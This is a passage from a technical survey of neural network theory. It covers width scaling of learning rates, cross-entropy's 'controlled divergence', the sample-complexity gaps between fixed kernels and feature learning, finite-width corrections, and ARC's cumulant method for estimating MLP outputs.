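The catapult and the edge of stability concern networks of a given width. People who train large models also need to know how to change the learning rate as the network gets wider. In the standard parameterization, they tune one learning rate for all layers, and kernel theory seems to imply that no choice of this rate is good.

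To see why, take one step of gradient descent and follow its effect through each kind of layer.

The output changes by order ηn, because the effects of its n changed weights add up instead of cancelling.

The gradient reaches a unit in the last hidden layer through an output weight of size about 1/√n. If there is another hidden layer below, the unit has n incoming weights, and their changes again add up instead of cancelling, so its sum changes by about ηn/√n = η√n. The same estimate holds for hidden layers further down, except the first, whose units receive a fixed number of input coordinates, so their sums change by only η/√n.

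The table shows what happens to these changes when the network becomes 100 times wider.

| Learning rate proportional to | Output | Later hidden layers | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | same | 10 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller |
| 1/√n | 10 times larger | same | 100 times smaller |
| constant | 100 times larger | 10 times larger | 10 times smaller |

In the standard parameterization, a learning rate proportional to 1/n keeps the output bounded as the width n grows, but in the limit the features don't change during training. If the rate falls more slowly than 1/n, the output diverges. Yang and Hu (2021) proved that every stable infinite-width limit in this parameterization is a kernel limit.

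Yet wide networks in the standard parameterization train well and learn features. Their best learning rate typically falls like 1/√n as the width n grows, much more slowly than 1/n. The learning rates reported for the original GPT-3 models fall roughly like n^(−0.65), although those models also differed in depth and batch size.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a common explanation, that real networks have finite width and take larger steps than the theory allows. But *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete.

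Haas and colleagues first considered catapults. In the standard parameterization, λ₀ grows in proportion to n, so 2/λ₀, 4/λ₀ and 12/λ₀ all fall like 1/n. A catapult can raise the maximum learning rate by a constant factor, but it doesn't change how fast that maximum falls with width. They confirmed this for the two-layer linear network by calculation and in simulations.

Everett and colleagues (2024) had proposed another explanation, that the n terms in these sums might stop reinforcing each other after many steps, so that the sums grow like √n instead of n. Haas and colleagues measured this in transformers of different widths. The terms did reinforce each other less as training went on, but the drop was about the same at every width, even after 2,000 batches. The outputs should therefore still grow without limit as the network gets wider.

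### How cross-entropy tolerates growing outputs

The paper's explanation is the loss function. The analysis above treats a growing output as a failure of training, which is correct for the squared loss. The error f − y grows with the output, so the next gradient is larger and makes the output grow further.

With cross-entropy loss, the error that gradient descent sends back through the network is bounded, however large the network's outputs are. A classifier's raw outputs, one for each class, are called logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities p, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The error is then p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so none of its entries can be larger than 1 in size.

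Suppose a step raises the correct logit to 100 and leaves the others near 0. With the squared loss and a target of 1, the error is 99, and the next step will probably overshoot badly. With cross-entropy, the error is practically zero. If the step had raised a wrong logit to 100, the error would be 100 with the squared loss but only 1 with cross-entropy. In both cases, a network trained with cross-entropy is far too confident, but its weights don't diverge.

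Haas and colleagues derive the following regimes for networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by SGD for a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity.

| Learning rate proportional to | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n or smaller | stable, features freeze | stable, features freeze |
| between 1/n and 1/√n | diverges | logits grow, training stays stable, features slowly freeze |
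| 1/√n | diverges | logits grow like √n, later hidden layers keep learning |
| larger than 1/√n | diverges | diverges |

Haas and colleagues call the two middle rows under cross-entropy "controlled divergence". At the upper end of this regime, every hidden layer except the first keeps changing by an amount that does not depend on width. Above the regime, the hidden activations themselves diverge, and a bounded error can no longer prevent it. The proof covers the stable and controlled regimes for a smooth approximation to ReLU, while the paper gives heuristic arguments for the unstable regimes.

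Bounding the outputs does not by itself keep the best learning rate from falling with width. If we apply softmax and then use the squared loss on the probabilities, the gradient includes the slope of the softmax. That slope is almost zero when the logits are far apart, so a network that is confidently wrong almost stops learning. In the experiments on synthetic data, the best learning rate with this loss again fell like 1/n. Cross-entropy avoids the vanishing gradient because its logarithm cancels the slope of the softmax.

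Cross-entropy can break the fixed-kernel approximation even with infinitely small steps, because it keeps pushing the logits apart when the target probability is exactly 1. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that a wide network stays close to its linearisation if every class has a target probability above zero. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the logits only need to differ by 2.2. A penalty on the distance from the initial weights has the same effect, even with targets of exactly 1. These fixes are compatible with the result on controlled divergence, because they prevent a slow drift late in training, whereas in controlled divergence the logits blow up after a single large step.

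Whether a catapult occurs also depends on the loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies linear networks with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. It proves that a catapult phase exists for a dataset with two identical inputs and opposite labels, and reports one in experiments on other data whose classes no straight line can separate. If a line can separate the classes, the three phases don't apply, because the logits that minimize the loss are infinite.

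### Experiments on fully connected networks and GPT models

Haas and colleagues tested the predictions on fully connected ReLU networks up to 16,384 units wide. They trained each network for one pass through the data, without momentum, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule, so none of these can explain the results.

The first experiment measured how far the weight changes in each layer moved that layer's sums. On CIFAR-10, with cross-entropy loss and a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, the effect did not change with the width n in the middle layer, grew as √n in the output layer and fell as 1/n in the first layer. These results agreed well with the infinite-width predictions even at widths of 512 and below, which is unusual for such predictions.

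With the squared loss, the largest stable learning rate and the best one both fell like 1/n as the width n grew, and wider networks didn't consistently do better. With cross-entropy, both rates fell like 1/√n in deep networks, but shallower networks could often keep the same learning rate as they widened, at least up to several thousand units. In these shallower networks, large steps switched off many of the ReLU units, which seems to have limited the growth of the activations. This growth is harder to limit when activations blow up in more hidden layers at once.

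Two control experiments suggest that high learning rates help networks learn new features, rather than merely fit the training examples faster. In the first, only the output layer could learn. With cross-entropy, these networks remained stable at very high rates, but their best rate still fell like 1/n. The second used networks without nonlinearities, which can only compute linear functions whatever their hidden layers learn. On MNIST, they too remained stable at rates much higher than the best one, which fell roughly like 1/n. In deep ReLU networks, by contrast, the best rate stayed close to the largest stable one, as we should expect if large steps help by changing the hidden layers.

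The choice of loss also mattered much less under the maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales each layer so that all of them keep learning. Cross-entropy's advantage in the standard parameterization therefore seems to come largely from the higher learning rates it allows.

The language models were small GPT-style transformers with six blocks and widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD, both the best learning rate and the largest stable one again fell like 1/√n. But people train language models with Adam, and the evidence for controlled divergence is weaker for Adam.

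Adam rescales the gradients, so hidden layers should keep learning when the learning rate is proportional to 1/n, and rates that shrink more slowly should become unstable as the width n grows. In the experiments, the best rate fell only like 1/√n. The trainable scale parameters in the normalisation layers seem to cause this difference, because each acts like a weight on a single input and needs a higher learning rate in wide models. When Haas and colleagues froze these parameters, the largest stable rate fell approximately like 1/n, as predicted, but they ran each Adam setting only once.

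The prediction also failed for the logits, which should have grown with width under Adam with a learning rate proportional to 1/n but didn't. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, which is much larger than the width of these models. The growth should appear only in models whose width exceeds their vocabulary size, which is not the case for most language models.

Even where controlled divergence works as predicted, it leaves the first layer of a wide network frozen. Haas and colleagues tested how much this matters on a dataset with 100 input coordinates, only two of which determine the label. With cross-entropy, a network with one hidden layer can use the same learning rate at any width, because it has no later hidden layers to blow up. Its first layer keeps learning at any width, and the network generalised well even when very wide. With two hidden layers, the learning rate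 had to shrink with the width n, as 1/√n. The first layer no longer learned which two coordinates to use, and the networks generalised worse as they got wider.

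## Proofs that fixed kernels can need far more data

Haas and colleagues' networks generalised worse when their first layer stopped learning which 2 of the 100 input coordinates determined the label. For tasks like this, theorists can prove how many examples a fixed kernel needs and compare that with how many a network needs after one or two steps of gradient descent. The gap can be very large, but it depends on the inputs and the target function, and the kernel does better on some tasks.

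### Counting what a kernel has to fit

A single-index target is a function of one hidden direction, y = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions. A multi-index target depends on a few hidden directions. Suppose d = 100, the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d = 10, and the target is s³ − 3s with s = u·x. A learner that is given this formula needs only 99 more numbers to specify u.

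Learning with a fixed kernel is much harder. The kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network stays the same if we rotate all the inputs together, since rotation doesn't change their inner products. It therefore doesn't favor u over any other direction, and training on the labels can't change that.

Polynomials on a sphere split into groups called spherical harmonics, one group for each degree, and functions from different groups are uncorrelated. The number of independent harmonics of degree k is

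B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) × C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For d = 100 and k = 3 this is (104/3) × 4,950 = 171,600. Our target belongs to the degree-3 group, apart from a small correction (the 3 in 3s should be 2.94). It is a single vector in a space of 171,600 dimensions.

Whatever its loss function or noise term, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of m functions, K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₘ), one for each training example. The degree-3 parts of these functions span at most m of the 171,600 dimensions. The training inputs contain no information about u, and by symmetry the target has the same average squared component along every dimension. On average over the possible directions u, the m functions can therefore reproduce at most a fraction m/171,600 of the target's variance, which is 0.6% for 1,000 examples, 6% for 10,000 and 58%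 for 100,000. This limit would hold even if someone who knew the target chose the weights.

For large d, the number of harmonics is about d^k/k!, so a polynomial of degree k needs on the order of d^k examples. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved a sharper and more general result for any target function and every rotation-invariant kernel, including the NTKs of deep fully connected networks. If m is well below d^(l+1), no such kernel can do better than the best polynomial of degree l. If m is also well above d^l, kernel ridge regression matches that polynomial, even with almost no regularisation. The error therefore falls in steps as m grows. For s³ − 3s, which has no linear or quadratic part, the kernel does no better than always guessing zero until m is close to d³.

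The counting argument applies to hidden units as well as examples. A frozen random layer of n units supplies n fixed functions, so it needs about d^k units to fit the target, even with unlimited data. This limits what we can conclude from Sernau's point that an infinite frozen layer already contains every useful unit. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues with up to 100 dimensions, networks with a frozen hidden layer did no better than a constant prediction on a simple quadratic function.

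### How one gradient step finds the direction

A network can avoid needing this much data by first turning its hidden weights towards u. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a unit with incoming weights w is active when w·x > 0. If the network's output starts at zero, the first gradient step changes w by the average of yx, counting only the inputs on which the unit is active, times a factor that depends on the unit's output weight.

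For normally distributed inputs, the target y = s² − 1 and a w of length 1, this average is

(2c u − c² w)/√(2π), where c = u·w.

In 100 dimensions, a random w typically has an overlap c of about ±0.1 with u. For c = 0.1, the average is 0.080u − 0.004w. The step points almost exactly along the hidden direction, although the unit started nearly at right angles to it. But the gradient has a length of only about 0.08, so the learning rate has to be of order √d, around 10 here, to turn the weights substantially.

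A real training set gives only an estimate of this average. With m examples, the estimate has an error of about 1/√m in each coordinate, for a total error of about √(d/m). The useful part has length about 1/√d, which exceeds the error only if m is larger than d², or roughly 10,000 examples for d = 100.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved this for polynomials of degree k that depend on r hidden directions of a d-dimensional input, in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*. Their procedure subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, then takes one gradient step of size about √d on the first layer, with enough weight decay to erase the initial weights. It then redraws the biases and fits only the output weights. About d²r + dr^k examples are enough, compared with d^k for a fixed kernel. For d = 100, r = 2 and k = 6, that is about 26,000 instead of 10¹²,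 ignoring constants.

After the first step, the hidden weights lie almost entirely within the r useful directions. The rest of training is ordinary regression with fixed features, but in r dimensions instead of d. The after-kernel experiments suggested that kernel regression works well once training has produced the right kernel, and this is a provable case of that.

Damian and colleagues also ran the procedure on a small example with d = 10, where the target was the sum of a quadratic and a degree-4 polynomial of one direction. The NTK and a frozen random layer learned only the quadratic part, leaving half of the target's variance unexplained. The network's error fell from the level of guessing to almost zero without leveling off at one half.

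The same theory is relevant to the dispute over transfer learning. If a second task depends on the same r directions, retraining the output weights takes about r^k examples, however large d is, while a fixed kernel would again need about d^k.

### When the gradient carries no signal

The theorem requires the target's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs, to be nonzero along every hidden direction. The target s² − 1 satisfies this, but s³ − 3s doesn't, because its second derivative is 6s, which averages to zero. For the ReLU units described above, the average of yx over a unit's active inputs is then exactly zero, so the first step gets no signal about u. Units with nonzero biases would get a signal of length only about 1/d, and detecting it would take about d³ examples, no fewer than the kernel needs. One such gradient step therefore gives no advantage on the target used in the counting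 example. If we add a quadratic term to the target, the first step can find u, and the network can then fit the cubic part as well.

Damian and colleagues argue that some condition like this is unavoidable. For each degree k, there are polynomials of one hidden direction that gradient descent should not be able to learn from fewer than about d^(k/2) examples. They call the argument heuristic because it treats the random errors in a gradient as if an adversary had chosen them. They also assume that the method uses the labels only through averages of y times some function of x, which is no longer true after a second step on the same data.

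### Step size and a second step

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies the first gradient step in networks whose width, number of training examples and input dimension all grow in proportion. With so few examples, a rotation-invariant kernel can learn only the linear part of a target function.

The first gradient has a very simple form in this setting. Every hidden unit moves along nearly the same vector,

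β = (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

by an amount proportional to its output weight. The change to the weight matrix is therefore close to rank one, meaning a single column times a single row. The vector β is an estimate of the target's linear part, so for a single-index target it points partly along u, provided that g has a linear part.

The effect depends on the learning rate. In the scaling used by Ba and colleagues, a rate of order one moves each unit's weights by about 1/√n of their length, which is 1% at a width of 10,000. This is enough to improve the features because all the units move along the same line. But they prove that the network still can't beat the best linear function of the inputs, at least for activation functions with φ(−z) = −φ(z). With a rate of order √n, each unit's weights move by about their own length, and the network can do better than any rotation-invariant kernel. If the activation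 function and g are both the error function, the network's test error is at most of order d/m.

The proof covers only networks whose output weights are fitted on a second, independent set of examples, and its error bound shows an improvement over the kernel only for certain combinations of activation function and target. Ba and colleagues expect most targets to need more than one step, even if they depend on a single direction.

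In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) worked out what a second gradient step adds to the weights. If the learning rates of the two steps are proportional to n^a and n^b, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step can add b/(1/2 − a) new directions, rounded down and limited by the degree of the activation function. For a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the formula gives two. If a + b is below 1/2, the second step adds none, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one longer step.

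The usefulness of the new directions depends on whether the second step reuses the examples from the first. After the first step, the hidden sums for example i contain a multiple of β·xᵢ. If the first step used example i to compute β, then β·xᵢ contains the label yᵢ multiplied by about d/m. The second gradient includes an average of yᵢ(β·xᵢ)²xᵢ, so reusing the examples adds a term proportional to the average of yᵢ³xᵢ.

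That is enough to reveal the direction when the label is s³ − 3s. Although this label is uncorrelated with s, its cube is correlated with s, because s(s³ − 3s)³ has an average of 324 when s is a standard normal variable. With fresh examples, β·xᵢ contains no copy of yᵢ, so the second step does not find the direction.

Moniri and Hassani confirmed this in a simulation with the same target, using 14,000 input dimensions, 40,000 examples and 20,000 tanh units. The second most prominent direction in the first-layer weights lined up with u when they reused the examples, but no direction did when they used fresh ones. There are about 460 billion degree-3 harmonics in 14,000 dimensions, so by the counting argument a rotation-invariant kernel could capture less than a ten-millionth of the target's variance. The simulation didn't measure the network's predictions, only its weights. For much narrower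 networks, though, earlier theorists had proved that gradient descent with reused data can reach a small test error on some targets without a linear part, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

### When a fixed kernel is enough, or better

The d^k bound assumes that the inputs vary about equally in all directions. Real inputs usually don't, and this can help a kernel a great deal. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, analysed inputs with d₀ useful directions of variance v and d − d₀ irrelevant ones of variance 1. The useful directions then contribute more to x·x', so the kernel gives them extra weight without using any labels. The bound then holds with d replaced by an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/v.

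The table shows what this means for a degree-3 polynomial with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, again leaving out constants.

| Variance of the useful directions | Effective dimension | Examples needed by a kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 64 or more | 16 | 4,096 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as it would if restricted to the 16 directions that matter, so feature learning can add little. In simulations with these dimensions, the kernel's error rose steeply as v fell, while the network's error rose less.

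Building the right structure into a kernel can also reduce the data it needs. Convolutional kernels are not rotation-invariant, so the d^k bound doesn't apply to them. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the explosion in the number of examples if the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input. The architecture already encodes this locality, which a fully connected network would have to learn.

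Feature learning can also make predictions worse. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, studied random smooth functions on a sphere, which have no special directions. A network that learns features tends to fit such a function with relatively few units, while the kernel uses all the units. The network's prediction is therefore less smooth than the kernel's, and its error falls more slowly as the training set grows.

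They suggest that the same thing happens when fully connected networks classify images. Shifting or bending an image slightly rarely changes its label, so a good classifier should vary smoothly under such changes. In their experiments, feature learning made these networks' predictions vary less smoothly under these changes, and lazy training gave better accuracy. This may partly explain why kernels did so well against fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. However, feature learning helped modern image architectures.

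### What this implies for natural data

Images clearly violate the assumption of equal variance. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images with 784 pixels each, Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels beat a linear fit and roughly matched a network with one hidden layer. If the images varied equally in all directions, a rotation-invariant kernel could do little better than a linear fit, because the dataset has only 60,000 training images and 784 dimensions allow about 300,000 independent degree-2 harmonics.

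Their explanation is that most of the variation in an image is in its coarse structure, which also mainly determines the label. They tested this by adding noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which makes the variances of the coarse and fine parts more equal. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly, and the network's fell much less. They also replaced the coarse structure with random noise of the same covariance, so that the classifier had to rely on fine detail. The kernels again lost more accuracy than the networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

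These experiments support the general idea, but Ghorbani and colleagues call their model "highly stylized", and one earlier result doesn't fit it well. Whitening shrinks the directions in which images vary most. If the labels depended only on those directions, whitening should have hurt the kernels, but Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that a regularised version helped them considerably. The labels probably also depend on finer structure, which is hard for the kernel to learn from raw pixels because it varies so little.

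The gaps that Vyas and colleagues measured on images are also much smaller than the ones in these theorems, such as 26,000 examples against 10¹². The gap for a natural task cannot be calculated in advance, because that would require knowing the hidden directions and how much the data vary along them. Simon and colleagues count multi-index models among the solvable settings that a theory of deep learning can build on, but note that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

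## Corrections for finite width and kernels that adapt to data

Real networks have finite width, so theorists can start from the Gaussian process and calculate corrections to it, both before and during training. The corrections before training are small and well understood, but those that could explain feature learning also depend on the number of training examples per hidden unit.

### The fourth moment before training

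In a random network without biases, the output f at an input x is normal once we fix the last hidden layer. Its variance is V = σ_w² S(x, x), where S is that layer's similarity table, and its fourth moment is 3V². Averaging over random hidden layers gives

E[f⁴] = 3 E[V²] = 3 (E[V])² + 3 Var(V).

A Gaussian process has only the first term, so the excess fourth moment is 3 Var(V). With one hidden layer, V is σ_w² times an average of n independent terms φ(zⱼ)², which means that

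Var(V) = σ_w⁴ Var(φ(z)²) / n.

For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and z of variance 1, φ(z)² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 5/4. Then Var(V) = 5/n and the excess is 15/n, the figure used earlier.

In a deeper network, each layer adds a new fluctuation of order 1/n and passes on the old one. On the critical line the old fluctuation keeps its size, so the total is proportional to L/n, with a constant that depends on the activation function. According to Bahri and colleagues, Var(V)/(E[V])² is about 5L/n for ReLU and 2L/(3n) for a deep tanh network. A 20-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 is therefore about as far from Gaussian as a 20-layer tanh network of width 133.

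Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, derived layer-by-layer recursions that give, for any list of inputs, the infinite-width kernel, the 1/n change in the average covariance, and the excess fourth moments. Cumulants are combinations of moments, of which the first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the rest are zero for a Gaussian. In these networks, cumulants above the fourth are of order 1/n² or smaller. Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved sharp estimates of this kind for the cumulants of the output and its derivatives.

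Yaida also extended the regression formula to these slightly non-Gaussian priors. The excess fourth moment makes the weight of each training example depend on the labels as well as the inputs, and it lets the labels for one output affect the predictions for another. Both effects are only of order 1/n.

The neural tangent kernel of a finite network is also random. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculated its first-order corrections with diagrams that physicists use to track such expansions. Their results matched randomly drawn networks once the width reached about 20. They also proved that for ReLU, the average of Θ(x, x) has no finite-width correction at all, although Θ(x, x) itself still varies between networks.

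### When depth grows with width

The expansion in 1/n assumes a fixed depth. In a ReLU network, V is a product of L independent factors, one per layer, each with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The logarithm of V is therefore a sum of L small random terms, and in a deep network it is roughly normal with variance 5L/n. V then has mean 1 but a median of about e^(−5L/(2n)). With 100 units per layer, the median is 0.61 for 20 layers and 0.08 for 100 layers. At 100 layers, most random networks have very small outputs, and a few with huge outputs keep the mean of V at 1.

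A finite network's kernels depend on its random initial weights, and this randomness doesn't disappear if depth L and width n go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. Hanin and Nica (2019) proved this for the neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ, in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*. For a ReLU network and a single input x, the mean square of Θ(x, x), divided by its squared mean, is e^(5L/n) up to constant factors.

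Such a kernel can also move. For one step of gradient descent on a single example, Hanin and Nica found that the average relative change in Θ(x, x) is proportional to the learning rate times

(L²/(nd)) e^(5L/n),

where d is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this falls like 1/n, as the lazy theorems require. If L, n and d all grow in proportion, it doesn't vanish.

They suggest that deep and wide networks may learn features even in the so-called lazy regime. The theorem gives only limited support for this because it covers one step and compares an input only with itself, so the change could be one of scale that leaves relative similarities the same. Earlier work by Hanin and Nica also showed that gradients become numerically unstable unless L/n is fairly small. They conjecture that a useful regime exists in between, where the ratio is small but nonzero and feature learning is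 weak.

Many networks have a very small ratio of depth to width. The fully connected networks that Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared with kernels had three layers of 2,048 units, and the fourth moment of their outputs at initialisation is only 0.7% above the Gaussian value.

### Estimating an average output without sampling

The results above average over random weights for a fixed input. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, have used the same cumulants to estimate the average output of an MLP (a fully connected network) over random inputs when its weights are fixed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this without running the network, whereas the obvious method is to run it on many random inputs and average the outputs.

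With one hidden ReLU layer and standard normal inputs, the average output can be calculated exactly from the weights. The sum at hidden unit j is wⱼ·x, which is normal with variance |wⱼ|², so the unit's average activation is |wⱼ|/√(2π). The average output is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its output weight.

With more layers, the activations are no longer normally distributed, and they depend on each other. Wu and colleagues track the activations' cumulants up to some order k. A weight matrix transforms these cumulants linearly. For activation functions, the researchers use a polynomial expansion and a formula that computes the output cumulants from the input cumulants, discarding higher-order terms. They read off the mean at the last layer.

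For a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls like 1/nᵏ. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a small enough target error ε², their best version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU. At width 256, with the same amount of computation, the best versions had roughly 1,000 times less error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight layers, tracking cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling.

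Deep networks are a problem for these methods too. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᵏ. The centre wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the methods "break down as the depth grows", and it is offering prizes for better ones. The main phase of the contest uses networks with 32 layers of 256 units, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

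The cumulant method's advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. When an event's probability is below 1/N, estimating it by sampling N inputs is less accurate than guessing zero. In four-layer networks, the cumulant method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, with a similar amount of computation. This interests a safety organisation because a dangerous behaviour might be too rare to turn up in any test.

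But these networks are untrained. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the "base case" of a proof by induction, with training as a much harder inductive step. The method uses a network's actual weights, but its error bound assumes that the discarded cumulants are as small as they are for independent random weights. Training makes the weights depend on one another and can make those cumulants larger. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by gradient descent on their estimate of the loss. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the discarded cumulants had grown.

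One proposal is to split trained weights into a structured part and a random part. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator. In this report's terms, the structured part is whatever feature learning has put into the weights, and nobody yet has a general way to find it.

### First-order corrections during training

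At finite width, the NTK can also change during training. Its rate of change involves a new quantity with three inputs, whose own rate of change involves one with four, and so on. Golikov and colleagues trace this hierarchy to Dyer and Gur-Ari (2020). For wide networks trained with small steps, the quantities with three and four inputs are of order 1/n, and the next ones are of order 1/n². To find corrections only to order 1/n, we can therefore treat the four-input quantity as constant and solve the remaining equations.

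After the one-hidden-layer linear network from earlier is trained on one example with label y, its exact kernel is 2√(1 + y²/n), and the first-order approximation is 2 + y²/n.

| Width | Label | Exact final kernel | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 6.32 | 11 |

The approximation is very accurate when the kernel changes little, a regime Bahri and colleagues call "weak" feature learning, and poor when the kernel changes a lot. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) extends the expansion to the end of training for deep networks. The trained network's prediction is then the fixed-kernel prediction plus a correction of order L/n, with an error of order (L/n)².

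The evidence suggests that stopping at first order is not enough for practical networks. No finite number of terms captures a catapult, and even with smaller steps, the quadratic model that Vyas and colleagues tested had a worse learning curve than the real network.

How much the kernel changes during training also depends on the number of examples. Suppose the linear network has m orthogonal training inputs, each with kernel value 1 and a label of 1 or −1. Suppose also that the outputs start at zero and the hidden activation vectors for different inputs start out orthogonal. The exact solution above then applies along the direction of the label vector, with y² replaced by m, and the kernel grows in that direction by a factor of √(1 + m/n). The growth increases with m because each label changes the hidden layer slightly and these changes add up in the same direction. With one example for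 every 100 hidden units, the kernel grows by 0.5% along the label vector. With one for every two units, it grows by 22% in that direction and by 11% in every other direction, because the output weights get larger.

### Bayesian inference with as many examples as units

The ratio m/n also matters for exact Bayesian inference. The earlier argument that conditioning on the labels can't change the hidden layers no longer holds if the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, and the posterior can then differ from the NNGP's.

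Li and Sompolinsky (2021) worked this out for deep linear networks. Their result is easy to derive with one hidden layer. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ (wᵢ·x)/√d,

with all weights standard normal. If we hold the output weights fixed and draw the hidden weights at random, f is exactly a Gaussian process. Its kernel is A·K(x, x'), where K(x, x') = x·x'/d is the infinite-width kernel and A = (1/n) Σ aᵢ². Everything that finite width does to the distribution of f is contained in the single random number A.

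For large n, the logarithm of the prior density of A is about (n/2)(log A − A), which has its peak at 1. The m noise-free labels add −(m/2) log A − mR/(2A), where R = yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y/m and yᵀ is the label column written as a row. R measures how large the labels are compared with what the kernel predicts, and it averages 1 for labels drawn from the Gaussian process itself. If m is fixed, the prior wins as n grows and A stays at 1. If m grows with n, both terms matter, and the peak moves to the positive solution of

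A² − (1 − m/n)A − (m/n)R = 0.

For labels twice as large as the kernel predicts, R = 4, and the solutions are as follows.

| Examples per hidden unit | A |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 |

So the overall scale of the function is the only thing the network learns from the labels that affects its predictions. In noise-free regression, rescaling the kernel by A changes only the uncertainty, because A cancels from the formula for the mean. With noise of variance σ², the rescaling has the same effect on the mean as dividing σ² by A. Rescaling doesn't remove the kernel's dependence on an irrelevant input coordinate.

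*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) applies this approach to nonlinear networks. It gives a closed formula for the test error of one-hidden-layer networks and an approximation for deeper ones. It also links such networks to Student's t-processes, which are Gaussian processes with a random overall scale. Ariosto considers the regime realistic because widths and training sets are usually comparable in size. This seems to overstate how close they are, since the convolutional networks in the matched CIFAR-10 comparison had 512 channels and 45,000 training images, or about 88 images per channel.

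### Rescaling or new directions

Other theorists find that the kernel changes direction as well as scale. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023) describe each layer with a nearly Gaussian distribution whose covariance shifts towards the target, and solve for all the layers' covariances together.

The linear network shows how both descriptions can be right. The labels fix one combination of the hidden activations, the one that the output weights read, and leave the rest random. Averaged over the hidden weights, the similarity between two training inputs x and x' with labels y and y' becomes

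K(x, x') + (1/n)(yy'/A − K(x, x')).

Each entry changes by only about 1/n, but the terms yy' form a pattern across the whole m-by-m table and add up to m/n along the label column. In the earlier example, with inputs at right angles and labels of 1 and −1, R = 1 and A = 1, so under the rescaling theory nothing has changed. But with one example for every two hidden units, the hidden layer's similarity along the label column has grown by 50%. The changes in individual entries are a poor measure of the overall change, for the same reason that the kernel distance was.

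In a linear network this new direction has no further effect on the average prediction. Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *From Kernels to Features*, use a theory that includes both effects and also find that adaptation reduces to a rescaling for the average output of a linear network. In nonlinear networks adaptation generally does more than rescale, so a theory with only a scale factor can miss what the network has learned.

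### A sudden transition in one direction

A single hidden unit is enough to show how a nonlinear network's posterior can pick out a direction. The target is the cubic from the previous section, scaled to variance 1, so y = (s³ − 3s)/√6 plus noise of variance 1, where s = u·x and u is the hidden direction. The inputs are standard normal in d = 100 dimensions. The unit has an incoming weight vector w of length 1 and the activation function φ(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. We want to find how large the overlap c = w·u is under the posterior.

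A random w has a density proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2), which strongly favours small overlaps because most directions are nearly at right angles to u. The correlation between the unit's activation and the target is c³, so with the best output weight the unit explains a fraction c⁶ of the target's variance. Replacing sums over the m examples by their averages, the logarithm of the posterior density is

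(97/2) log(1 − c²) + (m/2) c⁶,

plus a constant. The first term is the cost of finding the direction and the second is the gain in fit.

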